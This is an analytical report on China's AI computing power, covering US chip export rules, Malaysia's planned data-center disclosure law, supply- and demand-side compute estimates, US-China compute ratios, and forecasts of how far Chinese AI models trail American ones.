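The rule's authorship is also unusual. BIS's announcement credits two other bodies, the National Security Council and the Treasury Department, with ordering the rule and writing it. WilmerHale takes this as a sign of disagreement within the government. *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) reports that a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations said he had never seen a BIS rule that BIS didn't write. This doesn't make the rule unlawful, but it raises doubts about how eagerly BIS will enforce it, and the quality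 of the new records depends on enforcement.

### Malaysia's planned disclosure duty

Malaysia plans to collect its own data. Johari said on November 12, 2026 that a new law would require data centers to disclose their electricity use and the number of AI chips they import. The government also wants to know who operates each site and which large cloud companies are behind it. Of 117 approved data center projects, 55 had begun operating. The law does not yet require these disclosures, and the Digital Ministry expects to introduce a data center bill in 2027.

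The requirement will cover only chips subject to US export controls, which would leave out Huawei's Ascends. Malaysia could therefore have accurate figures for Nvidia chips and still undercount its total AI computing power.

Johari's immediate concern is that chips are leaving the country. He said that some companies had rented space in Malaysian data centers, imported chips and then re-exported them. Import counts and electricity records could help expose this. At the 1.4 kilowatts per chip assumed earlier, a site that imported 10,000 H100s should draw about 14 megawatts when they are busy. If it drew only two megawatts for months, it would be worth inspecting. But the low figure could also mean that the chips were idle or still in boxes, and ordinary servers could hide missing AI chips by using the same amount of power.

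Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia plans new law using data center power consumption* raises similar objections, citing variation in chips' actual power use and the lack of physical audits. Johari hasn't said whether operators will have to report chip models and serial numbers. Those details would be much stronger evidence than an electricity bill.

Malaysia also plans to charge data centers for electricity they reserve but don't use. This should make reserved capacity a better guide to what companies expect to use, since reserving too much will cost them money.

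Identifying the users will be harder. Johari says the ministry will collect customer information under the new requirements, but The Jakarta Post's *Not all Malaysian data centers face new US chip curb, Minister says* (2026) reports that most operators have confidentiality agreements with their clients. A colocation operator may know only which company owns the servers, so Malaysia would have to require that company to identify its own customers too.

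Johari has offered to help the US authorities confirm where chips are. Malaysiakini's *政府将立法监管数据中心，研究取缔管制晶片再出口* (2026) quotes him as saying Malaysia's government can provide the locations of the data centers using them. BIS could then compare Malaysia's count with its own licences and monthly reports. If Malaysian operators declared 100,000 controlled chips and BIS could account for only 80,000, it would have 20,000 to investigate. Some would probably predate the new rule, and the rest could have been sold without a licence. Neither government has promised to publish its figures.

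## Adding up a country's computing power

A total for China's computing power has to include rented chips, although they are the hardest part to measure. In ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* (April 2026), Aqib Zakaria estimated how much computing power Chinese companies had bought legally, smuggled in, got from Chinese chipmakers and rented abroad, then added the four figures.

### The supply estimate

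| Source | Central estimate (H100e) | Range (H100e) |
|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 194,000–1.35 million |
| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 | 560,000–1.1 million |
| Chips rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1.8 million |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8–4.8 million |

Zakaria is most confident in the figure for legal imports, because the sellers are public companies that report their sales. About 1.5 million H20s make up three-quarters of these chips but slightly less than half of their computing power. Most of the remaining computing power comes from A100s, A800s and H800s that Chinese companies bought before US rules stopped the sales.

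Huawei made about 700,000 of the 904,000 H100e in Chinese-made chips. Alibaba's chip unit, T-Head, comes next with 70,500. Zakaria counted about 600,000 of Huawei's older 910B chips, while Epoch AI later assumed about 300,000 when it worked out how much memory Huawei had used. Using the lower figure would reduce the total by about 100,000 H100e.

Estimates of smuggled chips can change quickly. Before the Supermicro case became public, Zakaria's median estimate for 2025 was 240,000 H100e. Adding that one case raised it to 312,000.

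To estimate rented chips, Zakaria gave each known project a range, then scaled up the result to allow for undiscovered ones. The largest uncertainty was a cluster in Johor, Malaysia, that Oracle operates for ByteDance. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* gives a far wider range of 670,000 to 9 million H100e. Its upper limit is the computing power left after subtracting what American AI developers rent. According to the post, 670,000 is more likely if press reports are accurate. That figure would reduce Zakaria's total to about 2.5 million.

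Zakaria's total is about 1.8 million H100e without rented chips. Epoch AI estimates that smuggled chips provide 660,000 H100e, roughly a third of China's computing power, which implies a total of about 2 million. The similarity between the two totals is weak confirmation because Zakaria took his figures for legal imports and Huawei from Epoch AI's data. A reader of his article pointed to a Chinese government speech that put the country's AI computing power at 1.59 million petaFLOP/s at the end of 2025. That would be about 1.6 million H100e if officials meant 16-bit operations, or 800,000 if they meant 8-bit operations.

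### Errors in the addition

Zakaria's range for the total runs almost exactly from the sum of the four low figures to the sum of the four high ones. This would be right only if all four estimates were wrong in the same direction. If their errors were independent, some would cancel out, and a rough calculation gives a range of 2.2 to 4 million.

The errors are probably partly correlated. A mistake in converting Huawei's chips into H100e affects only one line of the table, but a general crackdown in Southeast Asia would reduce both smuggling and renting. Some errors would partly cancel out. For example, if chips that investigators believe are in China are still in Malaysia and rented to Chinese customers, the smuggling figure is too high and the rental figure may be too low.

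The same chips can also be counted in both figures. An analyst who assumed that Megaspeed rented all 136,000 of its imported chips to Chinese customers, and then added the 50,000 missing ones as smuggled, would count those 50,000 twice. Huawei's chips can also be double-counted. Zakaria treats all of them as Chinese-made, including those with TSMC dies, so someone who added "illegally obtained Ascends" from another source would count them again.

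Zakaria didn't subtract chips that had burned out. Age alone makes little difference so far, because the older A100s and A800s account for only about 100,000 H100e, or less than 4% of the total. Smuggled chips may fail sooner or stay broken longer, since Nvidia won't service them.

Stored or idle chips are a bigger problem for estimating how much computing China can do now. ChinaTalk's *China's Weird Chip Surplus, Explained* describes China in 2024 as having idle data centers and "fake" clusters that supposedly contained 10,000 chips.

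The total also leaves out graphics cards normally used for gaming and design, which aren't in any of Zakaria's four categories. 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice and covers AI risk, reports that Chinese companies bought more than a million of these cards from Nvidia in 2026 to use for AI. If each were worth 0.2 H100e, a million would add 200,000 H100e.

### The demand estimate

Zakaria's colleague Nick Corvino approached the question from the other end in ChinaTalk's companion article, also called *How Much Compute Does China Have?*. He estimated how much computing Chinese AI services and training runs needed, then worked back to the number of chips:

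1. Running models for users keeps the equivalent of 237,000 H100s busy around the clock.
2. Chips serving users are busy only 55% of the time, because traffic falls at night and operators keep some capacity spare. Dividing 237,000 by 55% gives 431,000 H100e.
3. Training takes 298 million H100e-hours a year. If training chips are active for four months a year and busy for 80% of that time, each provides 2,336 hours, so China needs about 128,000 H100e for training.
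4. Together, these come to about 558,000 H100e, which Corvino treats as the minimum that China must have installed.
5. He assumes that only 20% of all the chips China has bought are working at any given moment. Dividing 558,000 by 20% gives 2.8 million.

The largest item in the first step is companies' use of models through APIs, at about 50,000 H100e. Corvino started from OpenAI's disclosure that around 200 organizations each used more than a trillion tokens a year and about 9,000 each used more than 10 billion. At 0.8 million tokens per H100e-hour, those customers need at least 41,000 H100e. He then added rough guesses for other American providers and assumed that Chinese demand was about 40% of the American total. He is least confident in his estimate of 45,000 H100e for surveillance, military and industrial systems.

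Corvino's estimate for casual users, one of the smaller items, looks too low. He estimates that 300 million casual users, at about 1,000 tokens a day each, need only 1,000 H100e. At the rate he uses for companies, they would need almost 16,000. Casual users may get answers from much smaller models, which would explain some of the difference. The later divisions multiply any error in the first step by about nine, so an extra 15,000 busy chips would add about 136,000 H100e to the final total.

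The training figure starts from the 2.788 million H800-hours that DeepSeek disclosed for its V3 model. Corvino raised this by half because he thinks Chinese developers have reasons to understate their computing. He then estimated the number of runs and failed experiments at five large developers, ten smaller ones and five organizations linked to the state or military, and added video, image and self-driving models.

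### How much the agreement proves

The two writers didn't share their results until they had finished, so neither adjusted his number to match the other's. But Corvino acknowledges that both could be wrong in ways that happen to cancel out. His own total ranges from 1.9 million H100e, if 30% of China's chips were working at a given moment, to 5.6 million, if 10% were. Almost any plausible supply estimate would have fallen within that range, so the match could easily be a coincidence.

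The last step also seems to count some idle time twice. Corvino defines the 20% as the share of chips doing anything at a given moment, but he divides 558,000 H100e by it, and that figure already includes deployed chips waiting for work. On his figures, only about 271,000 H100e are busy on average, 237,000 for users and 34,000 for training. Dividing that by 20% gives about 1.4 million, half of his published total. His 2.8 million would be right if the 20% were instead the share of chips in service, busy or not, but that would mean 80% of China's chips were not in service at all.

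That would be surprising for a country whose companies rent chips across Southeast Asia and buy smuggled ones. Some of the unused chips could be too weak or too scattered to help the companies that are short of computing power, but this seems unlikely to explain most of them.

Corvino's scenarios for the end of 2026 raise the same doubt. If China's use of AI models grew fivefold and the percentages stayed the same, it would need about 11 million H100e, far more than it could acquire in a year. Chinese companies would have to make models more efficient or leave fewer chips idle. Leaving fewer idle is easier if many are idle to begin with, but then later estimates couldn't rely on the 20% figure staying the same.

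Corvino's work is better evidence for a minimum than for a total. If his workloads are roughly right, China needs at least half a million H100e to run them. But he can't use his method to distinguish between 1.5 million and 3 million, so the published total depends mainly on Zakaria's count and its uncertain figure for rented chips.

### Why the US lead ranges from 5 to 16 times

AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* puts US computing power at five times China's. Mint's *Why China can't win the AI-led industrial revolution* gives the same ratio, with the United States holding 75% of the world total and China 15%. Epoch AI's customs-based shares are 72% and about 10%, a ratio of about seven. 80,000 Hours puts the ratio at 16.

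Much of this variation can come from different definitions. Epoch AI's estimate of about 20 million H100e sold worldwide by the end of 2025 gives quite different ratios depending on which chips go on each side:

| American side | Chinese side | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Chips in the United States: 14.4 million H100e | All chips Chinese companies can use, including rented ones: 2.8 million | 5 |
| Chips in the United States: 14.4 million | Chips in China, including smuggled ones: 1.8 million | 8 |
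| Chips owned by the five largest US cloud companies: 14.2 million | Chips owned by Chinese companies, excluding smuggled ones: 1 million | 14 |

The last ratio would be higher if it included all American owners. All three ratios are valid, but the first is the most useful for judging what Chinese developers could do today. Analysts who use it should move any chips that Chinese companies rent inside the United States from the American total to the Chinese one.

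Spending gives a similar result for chips bought in 2025. AI Futures Project cites reports that Chinese companies spent about a quarter as much as American ones, and estimates that sanctions made computing power 60% more expensive for Chinese companies. On these figures, American companies got about 6.4 times as much computing power.

80,000 Hours gives no source for its figure of 16, but it seems to come from the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank. *United States vs China* (Heffernan, 2026) cites the institute for a "roughly 16×" advantage in training compute. The institute used the figure to estimate how far behind China would be without distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another.

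Another figure in the 80,000 Hours article fits this explanation. The article says the institute estimated that distillation closes about half the gap, and compares this to giving Chinese companies four times as many chips. The effect of computing power depends on multiples, so halving a 16-fold gap leaves a fourfold gap. 80,000 Hours therefore appears to have presented a ratio for training as the ratio for all AI computing power.

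American developers could have 16 times as much computing power for training as Chinese developers even if the United States has only five times as much overall. Corvino estimates that China has about 128,000 H100e dedicated to training. Sixteen times that would be about 2 million, or 14% of the chips in the United States. This shows that the institute's figure is possible but doesn't confirm it.

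The gap between the United States and China is largest when measured by chip production. 80,000 Hours says that the United States makes about 50 times as much AI computing power as China, which must count chips made in Taiwan for American companies as American. The Institute for Progress put Chinese production at 1% to 4% of American production in 2025 and 1% to 2% in 2026. These ratios help show how well China could manage without foreign chips, but they leave out most of the computing power it uses now. Legal imports, smuggled chips and rented chips make up 68% of Zakaria's total for China, and nearly all of them are American designs.

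Even a carefully defined ratio gives little information about the quality of the chips. ChinaTalk's *No Jensen, Not All Compute is Created Equal* compares two imaginary countries with 2 million H100e each. One has about 1.55 million chips, including 300,000 of the best, concentrated in a few data centers. The other has about 7 million chips, mostly weak, with its best 50,000 spread over several sites. The second country would struggle to train a leading model because its chips would spend much more time waiting for data from memory and from one another.

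### Checking the largest sites

Data on individual data centers help check both how many chips a country has and how concentrated they are. In November 2026, Epoch AI estimated that Huawei's site at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, had 7% of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest AI data center. *Huawei Horinger* puts the Horinger site at 81,000 H100e, so Colossus 2 would have about 1.2 million.

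Epoch AI worked mainly from satellite images and Huawei's disclosures. It judged when a building had started operating by looking for finished construction and signs that the cooling fans were turning. It estimated how much electrical power the cooling equipment could support, then converted this into computing power based on the chips available at the time. It estimates that Horinger grew from 19,000 H100e in June 2025 to 41,000 in May 2026 and 81,000 in August, and projects 141,000 in early 2028.

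Horinger uses 170 megawatts for its chips and other computing equipment, or about 2.1 kilowatts per H100e. If each Blackwell chip uses 2 kilowatts, as assumed earlier, a Blackwell site needs about 0.8 kilowatts per H100e. Comparing only the two countries' electricity use would therefore make China's computing power look much closer to America's than it is.

Another data center in Inner Mongolia is larger than Horinger. Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* estimates that it has 123,000 H100e, about 11% of Colossus 2, and that it may belong to ByteDance. ByteDance's reported cluster in Malaysia, at 91,000 H100e, is also larger than Horinger, so a list of sites inside China would omit one of the largest that a Chinese developer can reportedly use.

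Epoch AI projects that the Ulanqab site will reach 388,000 H100 equivalents by the third quarter of 2027. Supplying all of that growth with Ascend 910Cs would take about 330,000 chips, more than three-quarters of the 430,000 that Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026. One customer is unlikely to get that many, so the site will probably need newer chips or grow more slowly than projected.

### Forecasts for 2026 and 2030

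The Substrate post *Where will China get its compute in 2026?* forecast that China would acquire the equivalent of 320,000 Nvidia B300s that year, with a 90% range of 150,000 to 600,000. At about 2.5 H100e per chip, the central forecast is roughly 810,000 H100e. Legal imports of Nvidia's H200 would supply 60% of that total, Huawei chips made in China would supply 25%, and the rest would come from smuggled chips and Huawei Ascend chips made illegally abroad.

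It was reasonable to treat legal imports as the largest source of China's computing power. The Institute for Progress estimated that the new US rule could allow exports of up to a million chips to China, mostly H200s. But according to 80,000 Hours, the Chinese government told its companies to hold off on buying them, and Tom's Hardware reports in *Huawei could seize China's AI chip crown in 2026* (2026) that shipments stalled.

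The forecast for Huawei now looks far too low. A quarter of the total would be about 200,000 H100e, while Epoch AI's September estimate for Huawei's 2026 production was 880,000. If Epoch AI is right, China could exceed the forecast total without importing any H200s. The total may therefore be fairly accurate even though the forecast was badly wrong about where the chips would come from.

In December 2026, Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* projected the ratio between computing power installed in the United States and all computing power available to Chinese firms. In the first scenario, President Trump lets Chinese companies rent American chips through the large US cloud companies. In the second, the government enforces controls on renting and smuggling and withdraws the licences for H200 exports. Both scenarios depend on how fast China expands its own chip production:

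| US policy | 2030 ratio with slow growth in Chinese production | 2030 ratio with fast growth |
|---|---|---|
| Looser controls | 5 | 3 |
| Tighter controls | 17 | 5 |

Under looser controls, the ratio peaks at seven in 2027 and then falls. Under tighter controls, it rises from six to 12 in 2027. Rhodium Group thinks a muddled policy between the two is more likely than either.

If the United States had 100 units of computing power in 2030, these ratios would give China 20 units under looser controls if its chip production grew slowly and 33 if it grew fast. Under tighter controls, China would have 6 or 20. Fast growth therefore adds 13 or 14 units under either policy, and looser controls add about the same amount at either rate of growth. These figures are approximate because chips that Chinese customers couldn't buy or rent might go to American customers instead, which would increase the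 US total.

The projected jump in 2027 under tighter controls is plausible because companies can lose access to rented chips quickly. Losing all of them would raise the ratio from five to eight on Zakaria's figures, even if nothing else changed. Signs of a shortage had already appeared in the weeks after the November rule. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* cites reports that data centers in Asia had spare capacity and that the Chinese developer Zhipu had delayed releases because of reduced access to advanced chips.

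The case for fast Chinese growth is weaker. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to produce about 100 million H100e in 2028. If the United States kept 72% of that each year from 2028 to 2030, it would add about 216 million H100e. Rhodium Group's fast-growth case would then require roughly 30 million more H100e of Chinese chips by 2030 than its slow-growth case. Even in Epoch AI's optimistic scenario, Huawei makes only 12 to 18 million H100e in 2030. Smuggled memory probably wouldn't make up the difference. Epoch AI estimates that even if Huawei smuggled ten times as much usable high-bandwidth memory as China supplied in 2028, it would produce only about 11% as much computing power as Nvidia that year.

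## From computing power to expected capability

Rhodium Group's ratios for 2030 compare stocks of chips. An analyst who wants to forecast how capable a country's best model will be has to estimate how large a training run those chips could support, and then how capable a model from a run of that size should be. The first step is mostly arithmetic, but the second relies on the past relationship between computing power and test scores, which is much less exact.

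### The size of a training run

The arithmetic needs four numbers:

training compute = number of chips × peak operations per second × utilization × seconds

Utilization is the chips' average speed over the whole run as a share of their peak speed. Suppose a developer runs 100,000 H100s for 90 days (7.8 million seconds) at 40% utilization. The H100's peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic is 1,979 trillion operations per second, so the run would use about 6 × 10^26 FLOP. In 16-bit arithmetic, it would use about 3 × 10^26.

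The result depends heavily on the assumed training time, utilization and number format. In 16-bit arithmetic, the same chips would perform 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP in 60 days at 30% utilization and 5 × 10^26 in 120 days at 50%. Even with an exact chip count, an analyst's estimate would therefore span a threefold range, or twice that if the number format were also unknown.

A training run of 3 × 10^26 FLOP is very large by the standards of 2025. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP for GPT-4 and 6.6 × 10^25 for GPT-5, and that xAI used 5 × 10^26 for Grok 4. Alibaba used only 4.8 × 10^24 for Qwen3-235B, one of the best Chinese models of 2025. Under the assumptions above, a training run of that size would need about 1,600 H100s for 90 days.

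China's estimated 2.8 million H100e could, on paper, do about 1,800 runs of that size at once, so the national total does not limit a Chinese developer's largest run. That depends more on how many chips the developer controls, whether they can work together, and what else it needs them for.

### Why most chips never train a leading model

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much computing power five American developers had for research, training and answering users in December 2025:

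| Developer | Central estimate (H100e) | 90% range (H100e) |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 |

The estimate for OpenAI starts from the company's statement that its data centers could draw 1.9 gigawatts. Epoch AI allows about 1.45 kilowatts for each H100 or H200 and 2.09 for each Blackwell chip, including power for other equipment. With roughly three of the older chips for every two Blackwells, a megawatt supports about 945 H100e, so 1.9 gigawatts would support 1.8 million. The full model, which also includes even older chips, gives 1.74 million.

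OpenAI's reported cloud bill is a useful check on the estimate from electricity. The two agree closely for the end of 2025, when the bill implies 1.64 million H100e. For the end of 2024, the bill implies 506,000 but the electricity only 384,000. The figure for Anthropic is less reliable because it comes mainly from a memo to investors by OpenAI, a competitor. For Google DeepMind and Meta Superintelligence Labs, the main uncertainty is how much of the parent company's hardware the lab can use.

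The five estimates add up to about 6.1 million H100e. Epoch AI thinks 12 to 16 million H100e were running worldwide at the time, so the five developers had between 38% and 51% of the total, and OpenAI alone had 10% to 15%. Less prominent developers used some of the rest, as did companies running open-weight models, which anyone can download. Image generators, biology models, robots and recommendation systems also need AI chips.

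Even a leading developer spends only a small part of its computing power on the final training run for its best model. OpenAI divided its computing power about equally between research and answering users in 2025, which would leave the equivalent of about 870,000 H100s for research at the end of the year. Epoch AI found that most of OpenAI's research computing went to experiments in 2024. If GPT-5's training took 90 days at 40% utilization, it needed about 21,000 H100s, less than 6% of the computing power OpenAI had at the end of 2024.

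The kind of training has changed too. In pre-training, a model learns to predict huge amounts of text. Post-training, which follows, includes reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the developer's software rewards successful attempts. Qian, a researcher at GovAI who studies Chinese AI, cites an estimate by SemiAnalysis that pre-training's share of OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined computing fell from 67% in early 2024 to a projected 7% in late 2026, while post-training's share rose from 5% to 55%. Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI* gives almost the same figures for reinforcement learning, possibly from the same source.

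The standard rule of six operations per parameter per token covers only pre-training. If SemiAnalysis is right, an analyst who applied the rule to everything these companies trained in late 2026 would count about a ninth of the training compute.

A large national stock of chips may also fail to produce a very large training run if it is divided among many developers. AI Futures Project argues that America's fivefold advantage in computing power gives it a lead of only three to six months because both countries' chips are spread over many AI companies and other uses. If one country split 5 million H100e equally among five developers and another gave all of its 1 million to a single developer, their largest possible training runs would be the same size. The Chinese government could match OpenAI's end-of-2025 fleet by pooling 62% of the 2.8 million H100e available to Chinese companies, though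 much of the hardware would be weaker and many of the chips would be in other countries.

Chips can also change users without moving. In 2026, xAI agreed to rent Anthropic its entire Colossus 1 data center, with about 300,000 H100e, and part of Colossus 2. Colossus 1 alone added about a quarter of the computing power Anthropic had at the end of 2025. Customs records and sales figures would not show this increase.

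The leading developers' share of the world's chips is also rising, so an analyst can't safely apply the 2025 shares to later years. OpenAI and Anthropic together had 15% to 20% of operating chips at the end of 2025. If they quadrupled their computing power every year while the world total tripled, their share would double in about two and a half years. Their training runs could then grow faster than chip sales, but not indefinitely.

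### How closely scores follow training compute

Epoch AI publishes training compute estimates for some of the models on its Capabilities Index (ECI). The scale gives Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from June 2024, a score of 130 and GPT-5 a score of 150. These are some of the other models:

| Model | Developer | Release | Training compute (FLOP) | ECI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | OpenAI | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10^25 | 125.8 |
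| Grok 3 | xAI | February 2025 | 3.5 × 10^26 | 138.7 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Anthropic | February 2025 | 3.3 × 10^25 | 141.6 |
| Qwen3-235B | Alibaba | April 2025 | 4.8 × 10^24 | 139.3 |
| Grok 4 | xAI | July 2025 | 5.0 × 10^26 | 147.4 |
| Qwen3-235B Thinking | Alibaba | July 2025 | 4.8 × 10^24 | 145.3 |
| gpt-oss-120b | OpenAI | August 2025 | 4.9 × 10^24 | 139.6 |
| GPT-5 | OpenAI | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10^25 | 150.0 |

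An analyst who ranked the models by training compute would get the order badly wrong. GPT-5 came out a month after Grok 4 and scored higher with about an eighth of the training compute. Claude 3.7 Sonnet beat Grok 3 with less than a tenth. OpenAI also appears to have used less training compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5, which came out about five months earlier and scored only 137. OpenAI had probably found that more post-training on a smaller model was a better use of its chips.

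The two Qwen models have the same estimated training compute, yet the second scored six points higher after only three months. Some of the improvement may come from extra post-training that the estimate doesn't fully capture. The estimates are also uncertain. Epoch AI labels those for GPT-5 and Grok 4 "speculative", and it gives none for many leading models of 2025, including Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, so the relationship between compute and capability is hardest to test on the most important models.

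The change in training methods also makes older data less useful for prediction. Epoch AI found that the best ECI score began rising 90% faster in April 2024, roughly when developers started to emphasize reinforcement learning and models that reason at length before answering. A formula fitted to models from 2022 and 2023 would have predicted much slower progress than occurred.

A developer's total computing power may be a better guide to capability than the size of its final training run, because experiments help it find better methods. At the end of 2025, four of the five developers in Epoch AI's explorer ranked nearly the same by computing power as by their best model's score. From most computing power to least, the scores were 152.0 for OpenAI, 154.0 for Google DeepMind, 149.9 for Anthropic and 147.4 for SpaceXAI. Only OpenAI and Google DeepMind were out of order, and the uncertainty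 ranges for both their scores and their computing power overlap.

Meta was the clear exception. It had about 60% more computing power for advanced AI than SpaceXAI, but its best model on the index, Llama 4 Maverick, scored 132.7. That put Meta a year behind SpaceXAI at the frontier's pace since mid-2024, which was about 15 points a year. But Llama 4 came out in April 2025, and Meta only made advanced AI a high priority late that year. According to the Associated Press' *As the World Debates the Risks of AI* (2026), by September 2026 Meta had a new model that ranked ahead of the best Chinese one on an index from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. Meta's chips were therefore a poor guide to its models in 2025 but a good indication of what it could do a year later.

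Google's position is harder to explain by timing. Google has owned more AI chips than any other company for years, yet in July 2026 its models were behind the best Chinese ones on the Artificial Analysis index. That index gives a lot of weight to coding and agents, so Google may be closer to the lead in other areas.

### How far behind Chinese models are

Epoch AI found that every model to hold the top ECI score since 2023 was American, and that Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14 months.

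Small differences in scores can change the measured lag by two months. OpenAI's o1, released in December 2024, scored 142.3. The first Chinese model to beat that score was Qwen3-235B Thinking in July 2025, a lag of seven months. But a DeepSeek model released in May had missed o1's score by only half a point, and the scores are uncertain by two or three points in either direction. With slightly different test results, the lag would have been five months. At 15 points a year, an error of three points equals about two and a half months.

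The gap in capability can also widen while the lag in months stays the same. Scores have risen nearly twice as fast since April 2024, so seven months of progress now adds nearly twice as many points as it did in 2023.

The estimates for 2026 differ partly because they measure different gaps. scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, distinguishes a backward-looking gap from a forward-looking one. The backward-looking gap is how long ago an American model reached the level of today's best Chinese model. The forward-looking gap is how long Chinese developers will take to reach the level of today's best American model, and it is the longer of the two if the leaders are speeding up.

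When the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 in July 2026, the pseudonymous analyst scaling01 calculated a preliminary ECI score of 155.5 for it. Comparing K3 with the nearest American models gave a backward-looking gap of 4.4 to 5.3 months, while lines fitted to each country's best models gave 6.1 months. The target for the forward-looking gap was Anthropic's Mythos Preview, which had an estimated score of 161. If the two fastest-improving Chinese developers stayed on trend, they would reach that score 8.6 and 8.8 months after Mythos Preview's release. On the trend for Chinese models as a whole, it would take 11 months.

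The choice of test matters at least as much. On the Artificial Analysis index, scaling01 found a backward-looking gap of only about 1.5 months for Kimi K3. Government tests have given higher figures. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* reports that CAISI, a US government center that tests AI models, judged DeepSeek's V4 Pro at the level of GPT-5, which was eight months older. The article adds that CAISI probably has its own political agenda. According to NDTV, the UK's AI Security Institute found that the gap was shrinking for open-weight Chinese models.

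| Source | Measure | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | ECI, average since 2023 | 7 (range 4–14) |
| NDTV, on UK tests | Open-weight models, most of 2025 | 6–10 |
| NDTV, on UK tests | Open-weight models, July 2026 | 4–7 |
| The Decoder, on US tests | Several subjects, 2026 | 8 |
| scaling01 | ECI, July 2026, backward-looking | 4.4–6.1 |
| scaling01 | ECI, July 2026, forward-looking | 8.6–11 |
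| ChinaTalk | General estimate, autumn 2026 | 6–7 |

All of these estimates compare published models. ChinaTalk would add about two months to its figure because Anthropic and OpenAI often use their best models internally for some time before releasing them, while Chinese developers tend to release theirs quickly. That would bring the lag to eight or nine months.

A new release can also briefly make the gap look smaller. According to the Associated Press, Kimi K3 ranked third on the Artificial Analysis index in July 2026 but ninth by September, after new American releases. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) found that open-weight models, many of them Chinese, had trailed by about four months and eight points since January. At 15 points a year, gaining eight points would take more than six months.

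In April 2025, a commentary predicted that Chinese models would probably match American ones that year. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) argued that this would not end America's advantage, because the United States would still have far more computing power to use AI across its economy. The prediction was wrong as measured by ECI, on which the best American model at the end of 2025 scored about nine points higher than the best Chinese one. But the argument doesn't depend on the prediction, because two countries with equally good models could still run very different numbers of copies.

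### Turning a 16-fold advantage into 13 months

The Institute for Progress, the source of the 16-fold estimate, also estimated that this advantage should produce a lead of about 13 months, according to ChinaTalk. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* gives the same figure for the lag expected from computing power alone. The institute estimated that distillation shortens this lag by about 6.5 months, based on limited evidence such as DeepSeek's distillation experiments with its R1 model.

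The calculation depends on effective compute, which Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* defines as training compute multiplied by the efficiency gain from better methods. If new methods are three times as efficient as old ones, a training run of 10^26 FLOP has an effective compute of 3 × 10^26 FLOP, because it gives the same capability as a run three times as large with the old methods.

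If two developers use the same methods, the one with 16 times as much computing power also has 16 times as much effective compute. Its lead is the time that effective compute takes to grow 16-fold:

lead in months = 12 × log(computing advantage) ÷ log(annual growth in effective compute)

If a 16-fold advantage gives a 13-month lead, effective compute grows about 13-fold a year, which is plausible. Epoch AI has estimated that the training compute of leading models grew four- to fivefold a year, though it has little data on closed models after early 2025. If training compute grew 4.5-fold a year, methods would have to become about 2.9 times as efficient each year to account for the rest of the growth, close to the threefold improvement that researchers have often assumed.

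Because the formula uses logarithms, large differences in the ratio produce fairly small differences in the lead. At 13-fold growth, the sevenfold advantage in Epoch AI's customs-based data gives a lead of about nine months. The fivefold estimate gives seven and a half months, which is already close to the observed lag and leaves little for distillation to explain. Each doubling of the advantage adds only 3.2 months, so a US rule that halved American developers' computing power would shorten their lead by about three months.

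The 16-fold figure is uncertain. ChinaTalk describes it as the ratio of the top American developers' AI computing power to that of the top Chinese developers, including what the Chinese developers rent abroad. If the top American developers are the five in Epoch AI's explorer, which have 6.1 million H100e, the top Chinese developers would have about 380,000, or 14% of the 2.8 million available to Chinese companies. If they had 30% of that total instead, the ratio would be about seven and the expected lead would be nine months. Better data on Chinese developers could settle this, but Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026) covers only American developers so far.

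The formula also assumes that developers turn computing power into capability equally well, and the examples of Meta and Google give good reason to doubt that. The formula is probably more reliable for a country than for a company, because a country's best model comes from whichever developer did best. If Meta wastes its chips but OpenAI or Anthropic does not, the capability of the best American model barely changes.

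### How fast methods improve

The growth rate in the formula is at least as uncertain as the ratio. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, an analysis published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies AI risk, suggests methods may be improving far faster than threefold a year. The analysis compares training compute with scores on the Artificial Analysis index to find how quickly the compute needed to reach each of several scores has fallen.

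A weighted average of these results gives a 60-fold improvement a year, so the required compute halves every two months. The median is 16-fold, with a halving time of about three months. The author expects about a 20-fold improvement over the next year. The average is almost four times the median even though both use the same data, so no single figure deserves much confidence.

If training compute grows 4.5-fold a year, the different estimates of algorithmic progress give these leads, in months:

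| Annual improvement in methods | Fivefold computing advantage | Sevenfold | 16-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 7.4 | 9.0 | 12.8 |
| 16-fold | 4.5 | 5.5 | 7.8 |
| 20-fold | 4.3 | 5.2 | 7.4 |
| 60-fold | 3.4 | 4.2 | 5.9 |

The same 16-fold advantage could therefore mean a lead of 13 months or six. Faster progress shortens the lead because the computing power needed to reproduce the leader's past capabilities falls more quickly.

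Unlike the other rows, the first row, from MIRI's analysis, measures catch-up progress, meaning how quickly the computing power needed to reach an already achieved level falls. Catch-up progress is probably faster than progress at the frontier, because later developers know that the result is possible, can copy published methods, and can train on a stronger model's answers. They may also have tuned their models to popular tests, which would make progress look faster than it is.

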